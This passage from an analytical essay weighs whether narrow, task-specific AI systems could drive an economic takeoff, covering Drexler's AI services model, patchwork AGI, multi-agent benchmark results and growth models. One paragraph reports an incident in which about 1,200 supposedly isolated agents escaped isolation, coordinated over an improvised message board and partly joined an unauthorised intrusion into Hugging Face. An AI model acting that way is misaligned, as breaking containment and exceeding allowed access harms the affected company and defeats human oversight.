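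McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. McCluskey accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's framework but thinks AI will be more general than they assume. They use a fixed list of tasks and extend a historical trend in which the last tasks take a long time to automate. McCluskey argues that AI broke this trend about a decade ago, when developers began moving from single-task systems to ones whose learning transfers between tasks. The change would barely appear in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023.

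Jones and Tonetti keep their list of tasks fixed because they treat new technology as a new way of doing an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. This lets them follow the same tasks over 70 years. But it also makes every task on the list essential for as long as the model runs, even if the economy could grow without that task.

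This matters for the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for at least several decades. Their examples include caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching a kindergarten class and playing professional sports. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires. Growth might require wiring buildings, but robots could build factories and more robots without professional sports. If people wanted more care and sport and machines could not provide them, the value of total output to consumers could still grow more slowly than the number of factories.

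McCluskey's forecast depends on robots being able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. McCluskey thinks robots' software can already learn well enough, and that robots mainly need more data, more computing power and ordinary hardware engineering. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for progress in software. McCluskey assumes that the rapid growth in METR's time horizons will extend to physical tasks, but self-driving has improved much more slowly, and robots still fail at most household tasks.

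If general-purpose robots arrived, σ would matter much less for human labour, because people would no longer be the weak links. McCluskey expects that other things, such as the supply of energy, would become the limits instead. With only task-specific AI, developers would need a separate system for each remaining task, such as wiring, kindergarten teaching or dementia care, and growth would depend on how quickly they could build these systems.

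## Can many task-specific systems add up to general intelligence?

A collection of task-specific systems could be general even if every system in it were narrow, as long as it could produce a competent new system for each new task. Eric Drexler made the fullest case for this in 2019, and researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a related idea in 2025. Critics doubt that narrow systems could divide up unfamiliar work and combine the results unless something in the collection had broad understanding. Experiments with teams of AI agents give the critics some support, but nearly all of them used general-purpose models in specialised roles rather than narrow systems.

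### Comprehensive AI Services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how companies develop AI products, whereas many earlier writers pictured advanced AI as one agent that rewrites itself. Developers choose a problem, train a system to solve it, then test and release it. Drexler calls the result a service, which delivers bounded results on a task with bounded resources and time. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Drexler uses the term Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) for a collection of services that covers every task.

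A system limited to one job can still have broad knowledge. Drexler thinks a superb translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. Developers could probably adapt such a system to other work quite cheaply, so not all AI in a world of services need be narrow.

Research and development is also a set of tasks. In AI, these include inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Drexler argues that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can eventually automate all of these. In 2019, programs could already search for network designs and training settings, although people had to define the range of options. Drexler expected people to keep that role for some time, but thought that even narrow automation could greatly speed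 up the testing of their ideas.

Improvement would then be "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". One service might find a better training method, a second might test it, and a third might use it to train a replacement for the first, so no service would rewrite itself. This circle of tool links could produce an intelligence explosion if each round made the next one fast enough.

Drexler also separates learning from competence. An expert who could no longer form new memories might still solve hard problems. Similarly, a released AI system can do its job without learning anything more, while other systems train its successor. The ability to learn new tasks therefore doesn't have to be in the systems that perform them.

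### The service that builds new services

Any fixed list of services will leave some tasks out. Drexler answers that developing a service is itself a task that a service can perform. According to Shah's (2019) summary of Drexler's report, when someone needs a new task done, the service-building service trains a new system or combines existing ones. If it can do this for any task, the collection can do any task, even though no single service can.

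Drexler divides the work of building a system into smaller jobs, such as interpreting the request, asking for clarification, suggesting a design, testing the new system and upgrading it after feedback. Software could find existing services that might help by representing tasks and services as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar ones lie close together. A request to translate a Portuguese patent would land near services for Portuguese and for patents. If no suitable service lay nearby, the software would pass the request to services that develop new ones.

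In practice, the collection's generality depends on how quickly and reliably it can build new services. A general-purpose model can attempt an unfamiliar task immediately. A collection that needs a month to build a new service could handle work that will recur for years, but not an emergency that lasts a week. Even a low failure rate matters when a project needs many new services. If the builder succeeds with 95 per cent of new tasks and the successes are independent, a project that needs 20 new services has only about a 36 per cent chance of getting them all.

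Much of the generality is also in the builder. To build a system for any task, it has to work out what people want, what would count as success and where to find data. The researcher Wei Dai raised this problem in a discussion with Shah, using the example of a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases to train on, and the new technology may be unlike any of them. A general reasoner might be able to make these predictions, but it could also replace many of the narrow services.

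Shah had no detailed method but generally expected AI to keep taking on more complex tasks, perhaps by splitting each one into simpler questions until existing systems could answer them. That may happen, but it doesn't follow from Drexler's argument about automation. The argument gives a reason to expect that AI will eventually be able to build systems for new tasks, but it doesn't show that the builder could consist only of narrow parts.

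### Would a single system work better?

Shah agrees with Drexler that services will come first, because structured designs tend to work sooner and with less computing power. But Shah expects a single general agent to beat services at most tasks once developers can build one. The main reason is that in image recognition and language processing, single networks trained end to end, from input to final output, overtook systems that engineers had assembled from separate stages.

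Drexler replies that end-to-end training is compatible with services, because developers can train each service this way on its own task and still get broad ability by combining many of them. This reply works well for translation, which has an obvious beginning and end, but less well for running a research project. Engineers would have to decide where one task in the project stops and the next begins, and a network trained on the whole project might learn a better division or do without one.

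Events since 2019 mostly support Shah's view. General-purpose models quickly overtook specialised systems in competition mathematics and programming, though specialised systems have lasted in weather forecasting and protein prediction.

Richard Ngo raised a different objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), arguing that many complex tasks don't split easily into separate parts and that combining modules to do something new requires a broad understanding of the world. If ten systems each wrote a chapter of a novel, for example, a change to the second chapter might require changes to all the later ones. Ngo adds that if many services need similar abilities, merging them would probably be more efficient.

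Shah replied that a service can have broad understanding, as the translation example shows, and that the service combining the others might itself consist of smaller services. Both accepted that much depends on how far tasks can be split, which neither could measure. Ngo thought a likely outcome was that services would spread through every industry but never become good enough at the hardest work, such as fundamental research, and that general agents would then overtake them.

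McCluskey, whose forecast of rapid growth depends on AI becoming general, reviewed Drexler's report in 2019. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the review in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). McCluskey accepts that software is normally easier to develop when it is modular, meaning built from separate parts with clear connections. But he thinks modularity matters less in machine learning. Programmers divide a program into parts partly so that people can understand and repair each one, whereas a training algorithm can adjust millions of parameters without anyone understanding them.

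Hanson replies that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that systems with much wider scope will need more. This is probably true, but internal structure doesn't make a system a collection of services. For instance, many large language models send each word through only a few of their sub-networks, but developers train those sub-networks together, and none would be much use alone.

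### Lumpy tasks and lumpy innovation

Hanson thinks the critics assume that some large groups of tasks are much more efficient to do together, so a single system will end up doing them all. He calls this task lumpiness. It differs from lumpy innovation, in which one advance gives one team a huge lead. He had long argued that innovation is rarely lumpy, and that a small AI project was therefore unlikely to improve itself suddenly enough to overtake the rest of the world.

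An innovation can be lumpy even when tasks are not. The transformer, for example, was a single large advance that developers could use in many separate systems. Conversely, a model that does thousands of tasks could improve through many small advances. A world of task-specific systems requires only that tasks are not too lumpy. Progress in that world could still be sudden if one new method improved many systems at once.

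Hanson judges how lumpy AI tasks will be by comparing them with companies' choice between making something and buying it. A carmaker might design its own engines, because they affect many other decisions about the car, but buy tyres from a supplier, because a contract can easily specify them. Companies tend to make things themselves when the work needs close coordination with their central decisions or when a workable contract is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson says most scholars no longer expect even unregulated capitalism to produce a few enormous firms, as Marx and Engels predicted.

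The comparison suggests that developers will combine two AI tasks in one system when each must constantly adjust to the other, and keep them separate when they can specify exactly what one system should output to the other. But the comparison relies on the difficulty people have coordinating large organisations, which AI might not share.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, explore this possibility in an economic model. In their example, coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse. A product needs both, so they measure competence by the harmonic mean of the two skills, which is the weak-link formula with σ at 1/2. A coder or writer working alone scores

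2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

A team with equal numbers of the two kinds of specialist has an average skill of 5 at both tasks, so it scores 5. A generalist with a skill of 3 at both scores 3, which is better than either specialist alone but worse than the team.

A second quantity, coordination, determines how large a team can usefully become. Larger teams can divide work more finely, but each member has more colleagues to keep up with. With coordination at 0.75, the level of the specialists in the example, output per person is highest in a team of six. If coordination fell to 0.5, the best size would be two or three, and output per person would be about a third lower. With coordination above 1, output per person keeps rising as the team grows, and a single giant firm could supply a large market. Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts.

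They give good reasons why AI agents might coordinate better than people. Copies of one model have identical parameters, and one copy can pass all its working notes to another. Those advantages are much weaker for different task-specific systems. A protein predictor and a contract reviewer share no internal representations, and neither could use the other's notes. A team of narrow systems can therefore benefit from complementary skills, as the coders and writers do, but it lacks the easy communication that might let AI organisations outgrow human ones.

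Even copies of the same model currently coordinate poorly. OpenAI researchers have found that agents trained together tend to end up working independently. According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI's Noam Brown attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that can work for longer.

### After general-purpose models

Drexler reconsidered the services model in 2023 and concluded that it still fitted reality quite well, even though the report had not anticipated anything like language models. Drexler had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers adapted it to particular jobs through further training and instructions. Drexler summed this up as "Generality facilitates specialization."

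Drexler argued in 2019 that a single general system would be harder to build than a collection of AI services. In 2023 he accepted that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, by showing that one system could have very broad abilities. He still saw no persuasive case for building powerful, unitary agents, but thought developers would probably build them anyway.

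Barnett used a cost example to show how a general model can make each extra task much cheaper. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett makes the related criticism that the 2019 report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task.

Drexler's account of AI improving AI has held up better. In 2023, researchers were already using language models to produce training data for other language models, without any model rewriting itself. By 2026, the leading companies had given a growing share of their research to AI agents, as Drexler had expected, but the agents were general-purpose models. Their work supports the claim that improvement can be spread across many systems, but it provides little evidence on whether those systems could be task-specific.

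### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means one system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may instead first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general alone. They cite Drexler's model, in which developers create services on request, as a precedent, but they are more concerned with general ability that nobody planned.

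In a patchwork, each agent passes work to whichever agent has the best skills or tools for it. If no single agent can do a task, the network divides it or several agents attempt it together. Some agents differ because developers trained them differently. Others use the same model with different scaffolding, the software that sets the steps a model should follow and the tools it can use. Scaffolding designed for one field can make an agent worse at others, so two copies of one general model may become different specialists.

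Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. The coordinator then combines the results into a summary. Together, the agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone.

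The example is less convincing as a case of narrow parts adding up to something general, because a single agent, the coordinator, makes all the decisions that need the broadest understanding. It has to decide what information the report needs, notice when a figure looks wrong and judge what the trends mean.

Several conditions would make a patchwork AGI more likely. Agents must be able to find and communicate with one another, and shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent already make this easier. Connecting them has to be cheap, or the network will stay too sparse. Specialists also have to remain cheaper than the most capable general models for many jobs, so that companies have a reason to use them. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to continue, because businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough.

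The network also needs a good way to assign work. Its abilities might grow gradually as new agents join, or jump when someone introduces a much better coordinator. There may be no coordinator if agents can buy skills from one another in a market. An incident in July 2026 showed that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without one, although they were not coordinating on the tasks they had been given. Imas and colleagues describe how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software packages and improvised a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how their work would be graded, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

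A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognise because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. The team that writes financial reports solves such problems, but not in enough fields.

The patchwork could include people. If AI agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the whole as AGI in a weaker sense. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen gave people a much larger role in a 2012 reply to Chalmers. He argued that intelligence depends on rich, constant interaction with the world, so a closed computer system could not make itself superhumanly intelligent. Superhuman intelligence would instead emerge from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies,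 which he called the "global brain".

Heylighen's network doesn't need general AI, because people supply the broad understanding. But this also makes the claim easier to meet, since a company whose staff use narrow software can already do things that no employee or program could do alone. To produce runaway progress, such a network would have to keep speeding up while people still made many of its decisions.

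### Teams of agents and single agents at equal cost

A team of AI agents usually generates more text than a single agent, and a single agent may also do better if it can generate more. Fair comparisons therefore limit both to the same total amount of text.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested single agents and five kinds of agent team on questions that require several facts. They gave the single agents and the teams the same budget of thinking tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model generates while it reasons. The single agent had the best score, or was statistically tied for it, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for either to reason usefully.

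They explain the result with a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let C be everything a single agent can see, M the messages that team members produce from C, and Y the correct answer. The theorem states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If one agent reads a 20-page document and sends a one-page summary to a second, the summary can't reveal more about the answer than the document does. An agent that makes perfect use of the document will therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the summary. Real models lose track of details in long or confusing texts, so a team can still win by dividing them up.

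The theorem assumes that the single agent has all the material that the messages draw on. This is reasonable when every team member is a copy of the same model. A protein predictor, however, is trained on thousands of protein structures and may have learned things from them that a language model has not, so its message can add information. Tran and Kiela's argument is therefore no reason to expect a single general model to beat a team of such specialists.

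The kind of task also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, with equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the earlier ones, all four kinds of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. This is the pattern to expect if Ngo's objection is right.

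By one measure, teams also amplified errors, by a factor of 17.2 when their members worked independently and 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could succeed more than about 45 per cent of the time, although this result does not hold under a stricter statistical test.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested that rule on simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. They compared a single agent with a team of three: one planned and talked to the customer, one used the database, and one advised on company policy. Over about 7,950 conversations with limited budgets, the team's success rate averaged 28 percentage points below the single agent's, with a 95 per cent range from 12 to 44. When Yang and Shi removed the budget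 limit in two cases where the rule predicted a benefit from using a team, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

Part of the problem was a badly designed handover. The planning agent could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and when ordered to change a record, the database agent failed to do exactly as instructed about three-quarters of the time. Yang and Shi had built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. A better-designed team of agents might have lost by less, but the failure is typical of what can go wrong when one system instructs another.

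The agents in these teams were general-purpose models, mostly copies of one model with different instructions. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, used different models with different strengths. Teams of four discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. On five benchmarks, they scored between 6.3 and 41.1 per cent below their best member. They fell short even when the researchers told them which member was the expert, because they tended to compromise between the expert's answer and the others'. Larger teams did worse. But because the teams compromised, a member trying to sabotage them did little damage.

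Groups of models do better when a coordinator learns which one to use. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) reports on a coordinator for three models with 8 billion parameters each. On a general-knowledge test, the best single model scored 78.2 per cent. The group scored 61.1 per cent after one round of training and 82.7 per cent after five. On short programming tasks, the group scored 88.4 per cent, compared with 72.4 per cent for the best single model. The results don't adjust for the extra computation needed to run several models.

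A learned coordinator can also use skills that don't show up in overall scores. The coordinator in *SciOrch* (2026) relied most on the strongest model in six of nine scientific fields. In the other three, it relied most on a different one, because a model that is weaker on whole questions may still be the best at reading a figure.

Some teams of models are cheaper to run than a single model. In *Maestro* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter coordinator called on models with 4 to 9 billion parameters only when it needed them, and the team used fewer tokens than single models that repeatedly examined an image. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter coordinator had the best results and the lowest cost of the systems compared on three benchmarks. That coordinator could call on specialist mathematics models, but also on Claude Opus 4.1, a much larger general-purpose model.

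*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a theoretical rule for when a team of agents is worth using. With a fixed budget, a developer can add agents or give each one more computing power. Adding agents is better only if it reduces errors faster than strengthening each one would. It helps less if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, so systems trained separately on different data may have an advantage, as long as they can communicate with one another.

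The coordinator seems to matter most. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team of models with 8 billion parameters matched a single model with 32 billion on a test of practical research questions. Most of the gain came from letting the coordinator reason at length, and letting the other agents do so added little. This fits Ngo's claim that combining modules requires broad understanding, because the coordinator was a general-purpose model.

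These experiments leave teams made up only of narrow systems largely untested, because every team included at least one system that could do more than one task. The cost comparisons also include only the expense of running the models, whereas in a world of separate systems there would be the expense of training each one.

### An example: developing a drug

Drug development already uses many specialised programs, so it is a good test of how far such programs could go without a general system. The table lists the steps from choosing a disease to deciding whether to approve a drug, and shows where a fixed rule could pass work from one system to the next.

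| Handover | General judgement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disease to target protein | Yes | Evidence from genetics, patients and failed drugs often conflicts |
| Protein to predicted structure | No | The amino acid sequence is all the predictor needs |
| Structure to possible drug molecules | Some | The predicted shape may differ from the one that matters in the body |
| Molecules to laboratory tests | No | Laboratories can use a standard test |
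| Test results to better molecules | No | The design program can use the measured scores |
| Best molecule to human trials | Yes | Strength, side effects and cost have no agreed exchange rate |
| Drug to trial design | Yes | The designer must choose patients, doses and what counts as a benefit |
| Trial data to statistical analysis | No | The analysis follows a plan written in advance |
| Analysis to approval | Yes | Common benefits may come with rare but serious harms |

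Drexler could reply that each of these judgements is also a task that developers could train a service to do. But they would have little data to train it on. AlphaFold's developers trained it on more than 100,000 known protein structures, whereas US regulators approve only about 50 new drugs a year. A service that learned to choose target proteins from successful drugs would therefore have few examples, and its developers would wait years to find out whether each new choice was right.

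Failures can also span several handovers between systems. Suppose a drug binds strongly to its target but does nothing for patients. The molecule may be poor, the trial may have included the wrong patients, or the protein may have little to do with the disease. A fixed sequence of systems might keep designing better molecules for the wrong protein. To find the cause, a person or system has to understand how the steps fit together.

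Language models have begun to take on this role. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) cites the Virtual Lab, a team of agents that designed new nanobodies (small antibody fragments). General-purpose models acted as different scientists and planned the work, with some guidance from a human researcher. The models chose AlphaFold and other specialised programs to do essential calculations, and decided how to combine them.

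In a world with only task-specific AI, people would have to make those decisions. McCluskey's review describes a similar arrangement, in which people divide the goal of curing cancer into narrower goals, with a lot of help from AI, and check each one. McCluskey guessed that a cure might take hours to months longer this way than with a general agent.

The delay matters more as the other work gets faster. Suppose people spend three weeks on each of the four handovers marked "Yes", or 12 weeks in total. That adds about 2 per cent to work that otherwise takes ten years. If automation cut the other work to one year, the same 12 weeks would add 23 per cent.

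## What would a takeoff with only task-specific AI look like?

With only task-specific AI, a takeoff would probably spread through the economy one task at a time, and people outside AI companies would notice it early. Its speed would depend on how quickly engineers could build systems for new tasks and collect the data to train them. AI tools could speed up the takeoff by helping the engineers, but a few very difficult tasks could delay its completion by years. Still, output might grow explosively without any system becoming general.

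This scenario assumes that each system does one task and that training it doesn't improve any other system. People decide which tasks to automate, supply the data and connect the finished systems. What happens next depends on whether the systems improve independently, some help with AI and chip research, or one can build others on request.

### Automating 10,000 tasks

Suppose an economy consists of 10,000 equally important tasks, and building a system for each takes 10 engineer-years. Building all of them takes 100,000 engineer-years, so 20,000 engineers finish in five years.

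Now suppose the finished systems help the engineers, whose productivity rises in step with the automated share of tasks, f, and has doubled by the end. The share then grows at a rate of

df/dt = 0.2(1 + f)

so f = e^(0.2t) − 1, and the engineers finish after ln 2 / 0.2, or about 3.5 years. Doubling productivity doesn't halve the time, because the engineers build the early systems with little help.

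Hard tasks can slow progress more than tools speed it up. If productivity stays constant but each of the last 1,000 of 10,000 tasks takes 20 times as much work, the first 9,000 take 4.5 years and the last 1,000 take ten, for a total of 14.5 years. If the tools also raise productivity, the total is about 8.3 years.

Alternatively, the engineers could spend three years on a system that builds other systems. If each new task then takes one engineer-month of work, they finish all 10,000 in about two weeks. The table shows the share of tasks automated by the end of each year.

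| Year | No help from tools | Tools double productivity | No help, last tenth costs 20 times as much | Engineers make a builder first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 49% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 82% | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 90.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 95.5% | 100% |

After one year, the tools have made a difference of only two percentage points, which would be hard to notice. Hiring could produce almost the same curve. If the tools gave no help but the number of engineers grew steadily by 20 per cent a year, the programme would take about 3.6 years. To tell whether tools are speeding up the work, an observer would need to know how much each engineer builds, not just how many systems appear.

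These numbers are invented. At $500,000 per engineer-year, the five-year programme would cost $50 billion, which is very cheap for automating a whole economy. The real costs are probably much higher, because if companies could do it at that price, they would probably have started already.

### Systems that improve independently

If no system helps to build another, AI research goes no faster than before. A better contract reviewer saves lawyers time, but building the next system takes engineers as much work as ever. Research in other fields can still speed up where a system does one of the steps, as AlphaFold does in structural biology.

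Total output can still accelerate even if no AI system improves another and no engineer works any faster. If automated tasks are free, workers can move between tasks and σ is 1/2, output is proportional to 1/h², where h is people's share of tasks. Automating 2,000 tasks a year removes a fifth of people's remaining tasks in the first year and half of them in the fourth. Output therefore grows by 56 per cent in the first year, quadruples in the fourth and becomes infinite at the end of the fifth.

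This depends on the engineers finishing the list of tasks. If the last tenth costs 20 times as much to automate, growth drops to about 23 per cent a year once only those tasks remain. All these growth rates are unrealistically high, because they leave out the cost of machines and the time workers need to retrain. But a sharp slowdown near the end is plausible, because the last tasks would be weak links.

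The order in which jobs change would depend on what each task is worth and how hard it is to automate. Translators might face competition years before electricians, and some might retrain as electricians in the meantime. Since every system would need its own engineers and data, workers could often see automation coming.

### Tools for AI and chip research

Some task-specific systems could help engineers build all the others, for example by finding bugs, choosing training settings or laying out chips. Engineers would therefore finish sooner by automating their own work first. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 tasks affect their productivity, which doubles as they automate those 500. If they start with those tasks, they finish them in about two months and the whole list in about 2.5 years, almost a year sooner than if they spread the 500 evenly through the work.

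If productivity rose tenfold in step with the automated share, instead of doubling, the programme would still take 1.3 years. People would also still have to collect data and connect the systems. If that work takes 2.5 of the 10 engineer-years for each task and no tool speeds it up, 20,000 engineers would need at least 15 months to finish the programme, however much tools speed up the rest. Adding engineers also wouldn't speed up data collection that takes a fixed time, such as the five-year clinical trials that a system for choosing drugs might have to learn from.

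In this illustration, the tools only help engineers get through a fixed list. An intelligence explosion would also require the tools to keep improving one another enough to outweigh diminishing returns. Research would probably speed up most in software, where engineers can test a change quickly, and less in chips, where they have to wait for factories.

Output might start to rise slightly later than with independent systems, because the first tools would serve engineers rather than customers, but it would then rise faster. AI engineers would be among the first to have their tasks automated. But they might keep their jobs for some time, because there would be thousands of other tasks left to automate and each engineer could automate more of them.

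### A system that builds other systems

If one system could build others for any task on request, the assumption that all AI is narrow would in effect no longer hold. A customer could ask it for a contract reviewer today and a bus-route planner tomorrow, much as people now direct a general-purpose model. The collection of systems would be general even if each one were narrow, as in Drexler's account of AI services.

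A more limited builder would still fit the assumption. For example, a program might train an image classifier from labelled pictures, while people choose the task, find the pictures and decide which labels are correct. That program would be one more engineering tool. It would become a general builder as it took over those decisions too.

In the illustration, a general builder leaves output unchanged for three years, and then people's work disappears in two weeks. In practice, companies would need longer to test the new systems and reorganise around them. But workers in every occupation would face automation at about the same time, so changing occupations would give them little protection. Research would speed up in every field, except where scientists had to wait for physical experiments.

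### The Goodhart singularity

General-purpose models might also have to learn the economy's tasks one by one. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects automated AI researchers in an isolated data centre to keep raising test scores without producing matching ability at real work.

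The argument starts with Reed's view that AI models become good at whatever they get to practise and are not accumulating a single general ability. He notes that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while being nowhere near able to practise law, and could keep losing at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, which builds practice environments for reinforcement learning. The company says one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. At that rate, 10 engineer-years would fix about 500 failures.

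Reed says that for most tasks, AI companies have nothing suitable for a model to practise on. The internet contains a great deal of advice about negotiating or running a company, but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He also says Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but does not play it very well. Programming is the main exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself. Reed guesses that without the internet, teaching models to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks are in that position now.

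He does not expect simulations to fill the gap, partly because AI researchers could not tell whether a simulated task matched the real one. Reed points to SWE-bench, a test of software changes, where the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the changes that automatic graders accept. His second reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so some of the information a business needs doesn't exist until it offers something for sale, and even a perfect simulator could not copy it before then.

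Reed concludes that AI companies will have to deploy AI throughout the economy to get the data they need, which will be slow and expensive. He expects them to take over one industry at a time, and organisations that hold detailed records of real work to become more powerful. AI companies could instead build their own factories and record the workers, but that would also be slow and expensive.

### Replies to Reed

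The transfer experiments contradict part of Reed's first step, because training models on mathematics or office work often made them better at programming. But gains in other fields were much less reliable, which is closer to what Reed expects. Reed accepts that he may be underestimating how well reinforcement learning generalises.

He considers the objection that models could learn from much less data (known as sample efficiency). He answers that efficiency makes no difference when there is no relevant data. That is true before anyone uses the model for real work, but afterwards efficiency would matter a great deal. Suppose a company deploys 1,000 copies of a model, and each handles ten insurance claims a day. A model that needs a million claims to become competent would take 100 days, while one that needs a thousand would take less than three hours. Efficiency helps less when results arrive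 slowly. For example, it might take months to see whether a model's advice on raising money for a new company worked.

Reed also doubts that progress in algorithms has made models much more efficient, and attributes most of the improvement to better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by combining training methods and public datasets from different years. It reports that between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. This supports Reed on the importance of data, although automated AI researchers could also do most of the work that improved the data. The experiment was small and used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether better filtering would help with tasks that nobody has recorded.

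Another objection is that automated researchers might not need data on every task if they could invent a method for continual learning, which would let a model learn any job quickly while doing it. Reed replies that the researchers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method was best. Patel, who answers similar objections without naming Reed, thinks other tests would be enough. One is to train a model only on text written before 1700 and see how quickly it works out general relativity. Patel also points out that developers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and that the same methods now help in many other fields.

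Tests like these could identify a better general method of learning. They are weaker evidence about work that involves customers, colleagues or machinery, because a method that learns games and physics quickly may still be slow to learn negotiation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is more optimistic, told Patel that once companies have fully automated AI research, limits such as the need for large amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly". This is a prediction about methods nobody has invented, so it can't be tested on today's models.

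The argument from Hayek shows less than Reed suggests. Human experts don't know in advance what customers will buy either. They learn by trial and error, and even an AI that needed real trials could learn from them much faster than people do. The SWE-bench example is also mixed. The maintainers would accept the other half of the changes, so the scores reflect some real ability.

Reed recorded the essay almost unchanged in August 2026, shortly before OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize problem. That result doesn't settle the dispute, because mathematics resembles programming in the relevant ways. Mathematicians publish their proofs as text, and a computer can check a formal proof without contact with the wider economy.

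### When work supplies its own data

If AI has to learn from real work, automation could still feed on itself, because more work would produce more data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, analyse an economy that works this way. People and machines can both do every task. People's productivity is fixed, while a machine's productivity at task i is

c_i × D_i^η

where D_i is the amount of data on that task, c_i measures how useful the data are, and η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.2, doubling the data makes the machine about 15 per cent more productive. Each time anyone does the task, the stock of data grows, so workers train their own replacements. Companies switch to machines when that becomes cheaper.

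In the basic version, data on one task are useless for every other, which matches the assumption that transfer is negligible. The economy also has a fixed number of workers and machines. As long as σ is less than 1/η, which is 5 if η is 0.2, machines eventually take over almost everything, but they do so very slowly. People's share of tasks ends up falling in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η))

where t is time. With η at 0.2, that is t^(−1/4), so each halving of people's share requires the time elapsed to grow sixteenfold. In one simulation, machines take over about 95 per cent of tasks in what looks like a sudden jump on a very long timescale, and the rest follow ever more slowly. Wages rise at first but then level off, because the benefit of better machines cancels out against the loss of tasks. When σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how well they use data, companies put most of their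 machines into tasks that already have plenty of data. Some tasks then stay with people permanently, and wages keep growing.

Growth becomes explosive when people can save and invest in more machines. A simplified version shows why. Suppose machines already do all the work, never wear out, and people invest a fixed share s of output. With D as the stock of data and K as the stock of machines, output is D^η × K. All of that output adds to the data and a share s of it adds to the machines, so K approaches s × D, and

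dD/dt = s × D^(1+η)

This equation has the same form as the one in which technology reaches infinity in finite time, with η in place of ε. If s is 10 per cent and D starts at 1, data and machines grow at 10 per cent a year at first, and become infinite after 50 years if η is 0.2 or 20 years if η is 0.5. If the number of machines were fixed, growth would slow because each addition to the data would help less than the one before.

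Farboodi and colleagues prove that this singularity can occur without spillovers between tasks, even if η is very low and machines wear out quickly. For the proof, they assume that all tasks are alike, which leaves out the demanding final tasks that add ten years to the engineering illustration. They also assume that data never go out of date, that every company can use all the data for free, and that enough data can make a machine arbitrarily productive at any task. In their model, the list of tasks is fixed, land and energy never limit the number of machines, and nobody has to spend engineer-years turning data into a working system.

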